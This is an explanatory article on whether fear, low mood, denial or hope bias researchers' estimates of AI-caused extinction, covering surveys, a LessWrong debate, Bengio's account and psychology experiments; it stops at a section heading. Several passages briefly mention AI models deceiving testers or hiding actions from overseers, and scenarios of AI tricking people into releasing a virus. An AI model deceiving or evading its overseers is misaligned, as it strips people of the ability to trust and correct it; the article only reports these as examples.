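# Emotional states as a source of bias in AI catastrophe estimates

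## What an AI catastrophe estimate is and how emotion could bias it

An AI catastrophe estimate is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. People in the field often call it p(doom), and for years they shared these estimates mostly with each other. In September 2026 the estimates reached a wide public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at the leading AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies in a post of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that the post drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), publicly supported him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%.

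Researchers' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from zero to certainty. No one can yet check these estimates, and extinction is upsetting to think about, so a person's estimate may reflect their emotional state as well as the evidence about AI.

### What the numbers claim

An estimate means little without an event and a date, and both are easily lost when it is repeated. Hubinger's estimate covers the decade to about 2036. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports him correctly, but the summary above it refers to AI wiping out humanity "this decade". A few days later, Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, restated the claim as more than 10% by 2030, which shortened the period from ten years to about four. Coxon's post may be the cause, since he wrote that AI's builders believe it could kill everyone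 "by the end of the decade", and the press reported his statement alongside Hubinger's.

Estimates differ in the event they describe as much as in the date. According to Axios, Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI, has put the chance of human extinction at 10% to 20%, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, a phrase that could cover outcomes well short of extinction. Some estimates are also conditional. The essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes two of the highest estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put extinction at about 50% without naming a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's figure is third-hand,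 and even if accurate, it is not his overall estimate of the risk, because he may think regulation or a slowdown quite likely.

Other studies set a much lower bar for "catastrophe". In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 areas of AI risk, and in 18 of them they saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years on current trends. Catastrophic harm meant roughly a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so those 10% figures are not comparable to Hubinger's 10%.

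### How far the estimates spread

The broadest evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. In its standard question, the group asks for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without specifying a date. It sent out its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, so the answers predate nearly two years of rapid progress. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. The quartiles cited in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* show how widely researchers disagreed, with a quarter saying 1% or less and a quarter saying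 25% or more. Some said 100%.

Answers in earlier rounds were distributed similarly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, 1,321 of whom got this version of the question. Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). The median then doubled in little more than a year, while the mean hardly moved. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion near the middle of the distribution can move the median from one round number to the next.

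The estimates also depend on who answers the survey. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for the latest round and got 2,052 replies, about 10%, of which it analysed 1,580. Its researchers think staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences and in the journal from which the survey draws its names. Respondents do not seem to avoid the questions about extinction once they have started. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, 97% and 95% of the 2023 respondents received or answered its two types of question that mention extinction. These figures do not show whether worried researchers are more likely to start the survey.

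Selection is even clearer in the estimates that make the news. Irving's 50% comes from a series of filmed interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. In the same series, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave extinction at least a 10% chance and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Palisade acknowledges in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* that it found its interviewees through its own contacts and that mainly those with something to say agreed to appear.

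Two small polls from autumn 2026 found the same lack of agreement. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October, and more than four in ten put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or more, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Omni's summary, *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, reports that three mathematics professors at one Swedish university answered 60% to 80%, others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group thought nobody knows enough to give a number.

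Forecasting specialists ask a more careful question and get lower estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters (generalists with strong records on short-range questions) and members of the public. In May and June 2026, it asked them about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly. For 2050, the figures were 1% and 5%. This is a lower threshold than extinction, but it excludes a future in which humanity loses control and few people die, which the AI Impacts question includes. That difference may explain part of the gap between the two surveys. Groups also differ on identical questions. Kauk notes that superforecasters'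 and specialists' estimates differed by roughly a factor of ten in an earlier existential-risk tournament.

### Why the numbers leave room for feeling

A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain tomorrow can look up how often it rained on similar days, and finds out the next day whether it rained. Someone estimating the chance of extinction from AI has no earlier cases to start from. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", and said in the same answer that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

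Critics take this as a reason to drop the numbers. Shendruk objects that a p(doom) sounds scientific without having data behind it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, argues in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim. That objection goes a little too far for a dated estimate, since humanity either will or will not have died out by the end of 2036. But the outcome would do little to show which forecast was better. If humanity died out, nobody would be left to compare them. If it survived, a person who said 10% would have given that result a 90% chance and a person who said 1% would have given it 99%, so ten years of survival would favour the lower forecast by a ratio of just 1.1 to 1.

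Without data, people reason through a chain of steps, and their estimate depends heavily on how each step feels to them. Suppose a researcher splits the route to extinction into five steps: companies build systems that outperform humans at nearly everything, those systems acquire goals that conflict with human survival, safeguards fail, the systems get hold of physical means to kill, and people fail to recover. If she gives each step a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the product is about 8%. At 70% each it is 17%, and at 80% each it is 33%. Adding ten points to each step, a change too small for her to notice or defend, roughly doubles the estimate.

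Experts disagree about individual steps in a catastrophe scenario. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, told Scripps News that he finds it "very easy" to imagine a smarter AI tricking a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, thinks such an attempt is more likely to fail, because the order, temperature and surroundings all have to be right. Larsen relies on how easily the scene comes to mind, while Xing describes a mechanism, but neither gives a frequency.

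Wording can also change expert answers considerably. In the latest AI Impacts survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When they were asked when every occupation could be automated, the date moved to 2098. According to Portfolio, the people who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large. The finding concerns phrasing and definitions, not emotion, but it suggests that factors other than evidence can shift AI researchers' long-range judgments.

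The popularity of 10% as an estimate could also make room for emotional bias. Axios suggests that inside an AI company, the figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Kauk gave the AI Impacts question to 241 large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, and got a median of 10.0%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. Of the models' explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk thinks it plausible that the models reflect an average of what people have written. A person can pick up the number the same way, and could then easily round up to it when worried or down to it when calm.

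### Bias, and what it does to accuracy

A bias is a shift in a person's estimate that their own evidence does not warrant. Fear biases a researcher's estimate if it raises the estimate without her learning anything new. Fear may also lead her to spend a month reading test reports, and if she then raises her estimate because of what she learned, the increase is not a bias.

Nobody can observe what probability of AI catastrophe the evidence warrants, so experiments are useful for detecting emotional bias. When psychologists give two randomly chosen groups the same information but put them in different moods, any reliable difference between the groups' average answers cannot come from the information.

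Arguments about AI pessimism tend to conflate three questions: whether emotion moves an estimate, in which direction, and whether the result is less accurate. Suppose a researcher's evidence supports a 10% chance of extinction by 2100, but fear pushes her estimate to 15%. Her estimate is biased upward, but whether the bias makes it less accurate depends on evidence she doesn't have. Fear brought her closer to the truth if a better-informed assessor, with access to test results she lacks, would say 20%, and took her further from it if that assessor would say 5%. An unbiased estimate can also be badly wrong if the available evidence is poor.

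### Mood, emotion and temperament

Psychologists distinguish moods from emotions, and the difference matters for these questions. A mood is mild, lasting and not about anything in particular, such as the flatness a researcher feels all day after a bad night. If a journal rejects her paper that morning and she gets angry with the reviewer, her anger is an emotion because it is about something.

Suppose a researcher is angry about something unrelated to AI when a survey asks for her probability of extinction from AI. Her anger is an incidental emotion because its cause has nothing to do with what she is judging. If she instead answers while feeling dread after reading the logs of a model that hid its actions from its overseers, the dread is an integral emotion because it comes from thinking about what she has to judge. The same dread would be incidental if someone asked her for the odds of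 a recession. The two kinds can also be hard to tell apart, as when months of work on AI risk leave a person with a general low mood that no longer feels like a response to AI.

Her office-mate has worried before every talk, deadline and medical check-up for years. He is high in neuroticism, the personality trait of being prone to anxiety, sadness and other negative feelings. Unlike a passing mood, the trait will still be there at next year's survey.

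Integral fear does seem to exist among the people whose estimates get the most attention. Coxon, quoted in International Business Times, wrote that AI executives choose sensible phrases for the press but "express fear privately". He is only one source, he is arguing for a position, and his remark doesn't establish whether the fear changed anyone's estimate. The survey figures above come from AI researchers and forecasters, but the surveys didn't measure their mood alongside their estimates. Most of what psychologists know about how feelings affect probability judgments comes from studies of other people doing other tasks.

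### Measuring a push

A shift of five percentage points is a much larger change for someone who starts at 1% than for someone who starts at 50%. Shifts from such different starting points are easier to compare in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability. On this scale, 50% is 0, 10% is about −2.2 and 1% is about −4.6. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 1.65 whatever the starting point, which raises 10% to about 15% and 50% to about 62%.

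| Starting estimate | After a push of +0.5 | After a push of −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 15% | 6% |
| 25% | 35% | 17% |
| 50% | 62% | 38% |
| 70% | 79% | 59% |

The 0.5 is an illustration and not a measured effect of any emotion. It does give a sense of proportion. The researchers at the lower and upper quartiles of the latest AI Impacts survey, at 1% and 25%, stand 3.5 apart in log-odds, so it would take seven such pushes to carry one to the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert moves by about 1.7, from 2% to 10%, on the assumption of rapid rather than slow AI progress. An emotional push of 0.5 would be well worth correcting in one person's estimate, yet it would leave most of the disagreement in the field where it was. (Answers of exactly 0% or 100%, which some researchers do give, have no finite log-odds, and no finite push could produce them.)

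### Four views

People who think that emotion matters here disagree about what it does:

- Fear and low mood raise estimates, because a person who feels bad judges bad outcomes likelier than the evidence warrants, and psychologists have several theories of how that happens.
- Denial and hope lower estimates, because extinction is painful to believe in and people find reasons not to.
- Sad people judge more accurately, because a low mood removes the rosy tint that most people bring to judgments about the future.
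- Fear of AI is itself evidence, because an expert's alarm may be a response to real signs of danger that the expert cannot yet put into an argument.

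## The view that fear and low mood raise estimates

Some people who think that fear inflates AI catastrophe estimates believe they have seen this happen among their friends. Psychologists have also proposed several ways in which a bad feeling can make a person judge a bad event more likely, and these could affect AI researchers even if the observations about friends are mistaken. However, the experiments reported below dealt with hazards such as nuclear power, and their participants were not AI forecasters.

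### An older fear that attaches itself to AI

One of the fullest accounts of fear as a source of bias comes from LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early argument about whether AI could kill everyone took place. In a 2022 post, a member who writes as Valentine and joined the surrounding community in 2011 described worry about AI on the forum as a kind of game that runs on the body's fight-or-flight system. He argued that a racing heart helps someone who has to act within minutes, but nobody can avert an AI catastrophe that quickly. He concluded that a person whose heart races at the thought of one is reacting to something other than her actual situation.

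He thinks she is reacting to a pain she already had. In his view, thinking hard about AI distracts her from the pain, as drink does for an alcoholic, and she mistakes what she still feels of it for a fact about AI. He was describing his own past as well as other people's. He wrote that his worst period, in 2015 and 2016, took him to the edge of severe depression and suicide.

Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, put the idea more cautiously and suggested a mechanism. In this hypothetical, many clever people suffered something as infants, before they had words or a notion of other people. They can't remember it, so the pain affects how the world itself seems to them. As adults, they can express it only by describing the world as horrifying, and they are good at building arguments. When others agree, they feel a little as if they have been heard, but the agreement doesn't comfort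 them, so they describe the world as even worse. A community of such people could talk itself into a consensus on catastrophe without anyone noticing why.

Valentine's father had a simpler theory, that people project their fear of death onto the world. His examples included warnings in his youth that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s, and the panic over the Mayan calendar in 2012. Valentine now doubts that fear of death explains all of it, but he sees the same pattern in talk about AI. A friend compared it to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever.

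Valentine thinks the concern about AI is real and some of the logic sound, and he had pre-ordered *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In the comments, he put the chance that AI risk is nothing but projection at "nonzero, but close to zero", and his best guess was that people exaggerate the danger but have not made it up. He claims that fear biases people's judgment of a real danger, but he doesn't say by how much. He also writes more about tone, attention and dates than about probabilities. He told one commenter that forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive may be too early, but he called slipping dates a slow and noisy way to detect the problem.

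He also argues that good arguments for catastrophe cannot show whether fear has distorted people's judgment. Someone can have a panic attack in a building that really is on fire, so proof of the fire doesn't show that she is thinking clearly. Likewise, a community could have sound arguments and still choose which ones to repeat by how frightening they are.

### Judging AI by how it feels

Feelings can affect a probability estimate even when no buried trauma is involved. In *The affect heuristic*, Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007) use "affect" to mean the felt goodness or badness of a thing, which arises quickly and automatically, and not always consciously. People attach such feelings, strong or weak, to images and ideas. They can then judge something by consulting their overall feeling instead of weighing reasons or searching their memory for relevant cases. *Affect Risk and Decision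 Making* (2005) compares this with the way people judge an event likely because examples of it come easily to mind, and lists probability among the things that people may judge by feeling. The shortcut saves the most effort when the person's mental resources are limited or the judgment is complex, as it is when estimating the chance of extinction from AI.

A researcher might have to judge one premise of an argument for extinction, that developers' safeguards will fail if an advanced AI system acquires goals that conflict with human survival. A full review of what she knows would lead her to 60%, but she doesn't carry one out. She has read about models that deceived their testers, and the thought of a system evading its overseers now frightens her. Her fear makes failure feel more likely, and she says 70%. She can give good reasons to doubt the safeguards, but the same reasons would have supported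 60%.

The best-known evidence for the affect heuristic concerns people's tendency to see less benefit in things they consider riskier. One might expect actual risk and benefit to rise together, since people have reason to give up dangerous things that do them little good. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that both judgments come from the same feeling about the hazard, and tested this in two experiments.

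In one experiment, Finucane and colleagues put participants under time pressure while they judged risks and benefits. The inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit grew stronger, as expected if hurried people have less room to analyse and rely more on feeling. In the other experiment, they gave participants information meant to make them feel better or worse about a technology such as nuclear power. People who learned only that its benefits were high also judged its risks to be lower, and people who learned only that its risks were high also judged its benefits to be lower.

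Some participants may have reached their judgments by reasoning, for example that a very useful technology has probably attracted a lot of safety engineering. The result under time pressure makes this explanation less convincing, because people in a hurry should make fewer such inferences.

The finding has since held up fairly well. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the information experiment in two larger studies with a stricter analysis, and again found a strong negative relationship across three technologies. They put the original correlation at −0.74, with a wide interval (−0.92 to −0.30). Unlike in the original experiment, telling people that a technology had few benefits did not change how risky they thought it was. If the same holds for AI, a researcher who reads that its benefits are overhyped won't necessarily raise her estimate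 of the danger.

These experiments apply only partly to AI catastrophe estimates. Participants judged how risky a technology was, which is a looser question than the probability of extinction by a certain date. The heuristic also predicts that people who dread AI will see little benefit in it, and some prominent worriers don't fit that prediction. Dario Amodei runs a company that builds AI despite his 25% estimate, and presumably expects the technology to do a lot of good. A single bad feeling about AI could hardly produce both judgments. Dread of one outcome, such as losing control of the systems, might still raise his estimate of that outcome without lowering his hopes for medicine.

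People who worry about AI have long known about the affect heuristic. Yudkowsky described the experiments by Finucane's group in a 2008 book chapter on cognitive biases and global risks, and he repeatedly warned readers that knowing about a bias does not make them immune to it. That warning also applies to his own later estimates.

### What a low mood brings to mind

The affect heuristic depends on how a person feels about AI. A low mood that isn't about anything could also raise her estimate of catastrophe by changing what she remembers. Psychologists such as Gordon Bower proposed that memory links events with feelings, so a sad person recalls sad material more easily, an effect called mood-congruent recall.

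Suppose the researcher knows of twenty cases in which someone tested a safeguard, and the safeguard failed in twelve of them. She can't keep all twenty in mind, so she estimates the failure rate from the ten she recalls. On an ordinary day, six of the ten are failures, and she says 60%. After a miserable week, she recalls failures more easily, so seven of the ten are failures, and she says 70%. Each case is real, and she has drawn the right conclusion from the ten, but the sample is biased. She would struggle to notice this because she can't compare the ten with the cases she has forgotten.

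In the 1980s, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed a more direct route, the theory of mood as information. They suggested that people answer a hard question partly by checking how they feel about it, and cannot always tell a feeling about the question from one they already had. The researcher thinks about the safeguards, notices a heavy feeling and takes it as a bad sign about them, though it came from her week. Under the theory, once she notices where the feeling came from, it no longer seems relevant, and her estimate should drift back towards 60%.

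Her estimate would be 70% in either case, but the remedy depends on the cause. If she mistook her mood for evidence, reminding her of her bad week should help. If she recalled a skewed set of cases, she needs the list of all twenty, because the reminder won't bring back the ones she forgot. If she dreads AI itself, her feeling has no unrelated cause for her to notice, and taking more time may be the better remedy, given how Finucane's participants responded under time pressure.

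The theories also differ on which other estimates should change. A generally low mood should raise her estimates of a recession and an epidemic along with her estimate of AI catastrophe, whereas dread of AI should leave the other two roughly unchanged. Heninger's "general factor of doom", a tendency of some forecasters to rate many different disasters as likely, would fit the effect of a general mood, though it could have other causes. Psychologists study the size of these effects by putting people in a mood and then asking them for probabilities.

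### How small pushes add up

Most arguments that AI will cause extinction rest on more than one premise. If a researcher's mood lasts while she judges all of them, it biases each judgment in the same direction. Ordinary mistakes partly cancel, because she will probably judge some premises too likely and others not likely enough.

In the earlier example with five steps, adding ten points to each step roughly doubled the estimate. A smaller increase of 0.2 in log-odds raises each of five premises from 60% to about 65%, and the final estimate from 7.8% to 11.3%. The final estimate therefore rises by about 0.42 in log-odds, twice the increase in any one premise. How much the increases compound depends on how uncertain the premises were initially.

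| Each of five premises | After a push of +0.2 | Final estimate before | Final estimate after | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | 59% | 65% | 0.24 |
| 60% | 65% | 7.8% | 11.3% | 0.42 |
| 30% | 34% | 0.24% | 0.48% | 0.68 |

In log-odds, a small push on every premise shifts the final estimate by roughly that push multiplied by Σ(1 − pᵢ)/(1 − P), where pᵢ is the probability of each premise and P is their product. This multiplier lies between 1 and the number of premises. It is close to 1 when the premises are nearly certain and approaches the upper limit when they are all very unlikely. The same low mood therefore moves a sceptic further in log-odds than a confident pessimist. The sceptic in the bottom row roughly doubles her estimate, but it is still under half a percent, so people are unlikely to attribute it to fear.

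Some people instead ask what would have to go right for humanity to survive. A low mood then lowers their probability for each of those successes. If survival takes three successes at 80% each, the chance of catastrophe is 49%. Lowering the log-odds of each success by 0.2 reduces its probability to about 76.6% and raises the chance of catastrophe to 55%.

All of this applies only to people who multiply probabilities to reach their estimate. Someone who adopts the familiar 10% from colleagues and raises it slightly on a bad day has shifted it only once. Even with compounding, the 0.42 shift in the middle row is less than an eighth of the gap between the lower and upper quartiles in the latest AI Impacts survey.

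### Objections to Valentine's account

Valentine's account requires something much more specific than the ordinary bad feeling that suffices for the mechanisms above, and his commenters challenged it. One found it implausible that a wide range of accomplished researchers had built arguments, collected data and concluded that AI poses a serious risk because most of them had a childhood trauma. That trauma would also have to impair their thinking about AI but not about questions where others could already check their success.

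Valentine replied that this was partly a misreading, since he wasn't claiming that AI risk is unreal. He said he had seen "shockingly basic things" turn out to be projection, and he didn't think people on LessWrong appreciated how deep projection can go. He suggested to another commenter that LessWrong has long attracted people with the mix of trauma, coping habits and life opportunities that leads to a fixation on catastrophe. Such selection could explain why the trauma is common on one forum, but it does much less to explain the high estimates in the AI Impacts survey, which went to published researchers whether or not they had ever visited LessWrong.

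Two commenters offered themselves as counterexamples. One claimed to be grimmer and more traumatised than most people on the forum, yet expected powerful AI much later than they did. The other had lived with an anxiety disorder since childhood and was not very worried about AI. Valentine replied to the first that most traumas don't turn people into alcoholics either, so one traumatised person with a relaxed forecast proves little. That is a fair reply, and two anecdotes are weak evidence. But if the effect requires a particular kind of trauma and particular coping habits, it is hard to name a person whose case would count against his view.

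Other commenters accepted that something besides evidence raises people's estimates, but proposed different causes. Nate Showell suggested that the end of the world gives people an excuse to neglect overdue bills and dirty dishes, which hardly matter by comparison. Another thought that people gather around short timelines for company, and a third pointed to the appeal of belonging to an enlightened in-group. In these explanations, high estimates are comforting, so people who feel fine could hold them, and a questionnaire about mood would not detect the bias.

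Valentine was willing to give up the trauma explanation. He said his main point was that people seem drawn to catastrophe for reasons unrelated to its truth, and that he knew of no other mechanism as concrete. In several replies he relied on a different idea, that frightening claims spread better than dull ones. He applied it to a commenter who believed that a single insight might close at least half the remaining distance to human-level AI, and who refused to give details for fear of helping someone build it. Valentine said he could not tell whether this was an honest report of a good model or an idea that spreads because it is frightening, so he treated it as a "maybe" and mostly ignored it. The commenter replied that they had written down specific predictions and stored them somewhere safe. If frightening claims do spread better, a group's estimates could drift upwards even if each member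 reasons calmly from what they have heard.

The suggestion in the post's title fared worst. Valentine had proposed that if 2028 felt basically like 2025, the community should stop and ask whether emotion was driving its predictions. A commenter he calls Oliver pointed out that most people with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so an uneventful 2028 would contradict few of them. Another commenter noted that a delay is evidence about when dangerous AI might arrive, but very little evidence about how dangerous it will be. Valentine conceded that he had expected people to have made predictions that events could soon refute, and that they mostly hadn't.

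Valentine offered no measurement of the trauma, and acknowledged in the post that if it plays no part, this might be hard to show. One commenter proposed measuring how bad people feel, using the PANAS (a standard mood questionnaire) or heart-rate data from a smartwatch, to see whether they feel worse once they become convinced of the risk. The commenter also suggested checking whether people who take up exercise or meditation become less convinced. Valentine welcomed the idea, but warned that other factors would confound the results and said he was poorly suited to run such a study.

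Even a clear result would not settle how likely catastrophe is. As one commenter pointed out, people can be terrified of something that is really coming. Someone who learns that fear has distorted the arguments has reason to trust them less, and then has to fall back on what she would have believed without them. The commenter thought that for many people this would still be roughly a 5% to 20% chance of catastrophe within ten years, which is high enough that what they ought to do would not change. Valentine replied that if the distortion is bad enough, people may have to deal with it before they can judge the danger at all.

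Another commenter suggested testing this without a questionnaire, by comparing what people pay attention to with what would be useful. Predicting when powerful AI will arrive is gripping, but in this commenter's view it matters less to strategy than its popularity suggests. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside AI models, matters a good deal but is not frightening. People driven by fear should therefore focus on predicting arrival dates and neglect interpretability. The commenter believed that AI safety includes both people who are driven by emotion and people who are not, and guessed that the emotional ones are the majority. Valentine said that this was his gut impression too. Neither had counted, and the test depends on agreeing beforehand how much each topic matters.

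## The view that denial and hope lower estimates

Fear of AI could also make a researcher's estimate too low. If she believes that AI will probably kill everyone, the belief is painful, and she can ease the pain by finding reasons to think extinction less likely. Economists and psychologists call this wishful thinking. It reverses the order in the previous section's theories, where she feels bad first and then raises her estimate.

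Hope can lower a person's estimate even if she doesn't lie or ignore any evidence. Suppose she reads two equally good papers on whether safeguards will hold, one alarming and one reassuring. She checks the alarming one line by line until she finds a weak assumption, but accepts the reassuring one after a quick read. Checking an argument carefully is good practice, so she never feels she is doing anything wrong. After a year, she knows many flaws in the case for catastrophe and hardly any in the case against it.

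People have plenty of room to talk themselves out of frightening beliefs about AI, because they can read the same test results in opposite ways and serious scientists have already worked out reassuring arguments. A mood questionnaire could miss this bias, since people who have done so feel fine. If calm people gave low estimates and distressed people gave high ones, that pattern would not show which group was biased.

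### Bengio's account of looking away

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has described this kind of avoidance in himself. After a BBC headline claimed that he felt "lost" over his life's work, which he denies saying, Bengio (2023) explained what he had meant in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He also offered a reason there why intelligent colleagues disagree so strongly about the danger.

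He began his research career in 1986, and for most of it human-level AI seemed so distant that he gave little thought to misuse or loss of control. Then he read a preprint of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the danger of losing control of AI. He understood the argument but did not take in what it meant for him and his career. He still felt good about his work, "somehow looking the other way" about catastrophe.

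When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for its failures, and took those he found as a sign that it was still far from being able to reason deliberately. Within a month or two its abilities had impressed him, and by the summer of 2023 he had shortened his forecast for human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

Bengio thinks the change was hard because it made him question the value of his work. He writes that most researchers want to see themselves as good people doing useful work, and that human nature leads them towards "finding comfort in reassuring arguments". He told TIME that it was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb.

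His account is good evidence that an eminent researcher can avoid thinking about a risk he understands, but weaker evidence that denial lowered his estimate. He was looking back after changing his mind, and he had ordinary reasons for his earlier view, since the systems in his laboratory were weak and most of his colleagues believed the same arguments. He changed his forecast when much better systems appeared, and someone with no emotional resistance would have done the same. The essay gives no earlier probability of catastrophe to compare with a later one.

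Bengio writes that cognitive biases most likely still affect his thinking, and he asks people on both sides to examine the emotions behind their certainty. He also describes how much he thinks about his grandson, then 20 months old, and how horrible he finds the possibilities. Someone who believes that fear raises estimates could use the same essay to argue that Bengio now worries too much. But in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he says he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry", and wanting this has evidently not been enough to convince him.

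### Wishful thinking under threat of a shock

Experimenters can test for wishful thinking by randomly choosing which answer is frightening. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) did this in five experiments with 1,714 people, reported in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*. None of the experiments concerned AI.

In the first, 60 participants in Amsterdam saw a striped pattern for 150 milliseconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. Before each trial, they learned which tilt was dangerous. If the dangerous pattern appeared, they had a one-in-three chance of an electric shock within eight seconds. Their answers had no effect on the shocks, and they could earn money for accuracy, which gave them a reason to report what they saw. The researchers regularly switched the dangerous tilt, so a general habit of answering "left" could not explain the results.

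Participants correctly identified the safe pattern 72.3% of the time and the dangerous one 68.6% of the time. They also stated how confident they were, which makes this experiment unusually relevant to probability estimates. On average, they put the chance that they had just seen the dangerous pattern at 48.6%, while the true rate was 50%.

The later experiments took place online and replaced the shock with a loss of money. The gap in the table is accuracy on safe patterns minus accuracy on threatening ones, so a positive gap indicates wishful thinking.

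| What participants judged | What they feared | Participants | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt of one pattern | Electric shock | 60 | 4 |
| Tilt of one pattern | Losing money | 221 | 17 |
| Overall tilt of eight patterns | Losing money | 426 | 4 |
| Majority colour among 100 dots | Losing money | 407 | 8 |

Across these four experiments, accuracy averaged 78.1% for safe patterns and 69.8% for threatening ones. In log-odds, that is a shift of about 0.2 away from the threatening answer. If the same shift affected each of the five steps to extinction in the earlier example, at 60% each, it would lower the final estimate from 7.8% to 5.1%. This calculation gives only a sense of scale, because Engelmann and colleagues warn that the effect varied too much between settings to predict its size elsewhere.

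In a neutral condition with no threat, accuracy was between the figures for safe and threatening patterns. Fear therefore made people better at recognising the safe pattern as well as worse at recognising the dangerous one, which fits a lean towards the comforting answer better than it fits carelessness. The effect also didn't depend on participants who wrongly thought that their answers controlled the losses.

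Ambiguity made the bias worse. In the shock experiment, the gap was about 2.5 points for easy and medium patterns and about 8 points for the hardest ones. Harder patterns also produced more wishful thinking in the other three experiments.

Paying people more for accuracy mostly didn't reduce wishful thinking. When the researchers raised the reward by a factor of up to 200, participants took longer and said they concentrated more, but in the first three experiments they were no less biased. In the dot experiment, participants had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots. Those who said they sometimes counted showed less wishful thinking when the reward was higher. The 36 who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no statistically significant bias, but they chose to count, so they may have differed from the others in other ways.

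These results contradict part of the researchers' own theory. They had started from a model in which people weigh the comfort of a false belief against its cost:

W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ)

W is the amount of wishful thinking, σ is how much a person suffers from anticipating harm, q is the chance of harm if the threatening pattern appeared, Z is how bad the harm is, and M is the reward for accuracy. λ is the mental effort of self-deception, which increases as the evidence gets clearer. Under the model, wishful thinking increases when the harm is worse and decreases when the reward is larger or the evidence clearer. Only the prediction about clearer evidence held up in every experiment. Raising the possible loss from 10 pence to £5 made participants more anxious but did not reliably make them more biased. Engelmann and colleagues therefore proposed a different model, in which people can deceive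 themselves without effort up to a limit that depends on how clear the evidence is, but cannot go beyond it.

If AI researchers behave in the same way, the horror of extinction won't necessarily cause more denial than a milder threat would. Denial should most affect the steps of an estimate for which no data exist. A researcher can test whether today's safeguards stop today's models, but she can't run a comparable test of whether a much more capable system would acquire goals that conflict with human survival, even if she is told to take the question more seriously.

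The experiments offer less support for the idea that hope lowers estimates. In the fifth experiment, 300 people started with £16 and lost 50 pence whenever a certain pattern appeared, while another 300 gained 50 pence whenever it appeared. Both groups could expect to finish with £8. The group facing losses showed wishful thinking of about 14 points. The group hoping for gains showed a bias of about 5 points in the opposite direction, possibly because some of them hedged by reporting no gain, since the accuracy bonus could make up for the missed gain if they were right. On this evidence, dread of extinction is more likely to distort a researcher's estimate than hope that AI will cure diseases.

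It is also unclear how much wishful thinking affects stated probabilities. A 2007 meta-analysis by Krizan and Windschitl found that people tend to predict the outcomes they want, but it found no such effect on their confidence or the probabilities they gave. Engelmann and colleagues think earlier laboratory studies missed the effect because they nearly always offered gains. Their shock experiment found a small effect on stated confidence, but participants were judging a picture they had just glimpsed, not the long-term future.

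### Giving good news more weight

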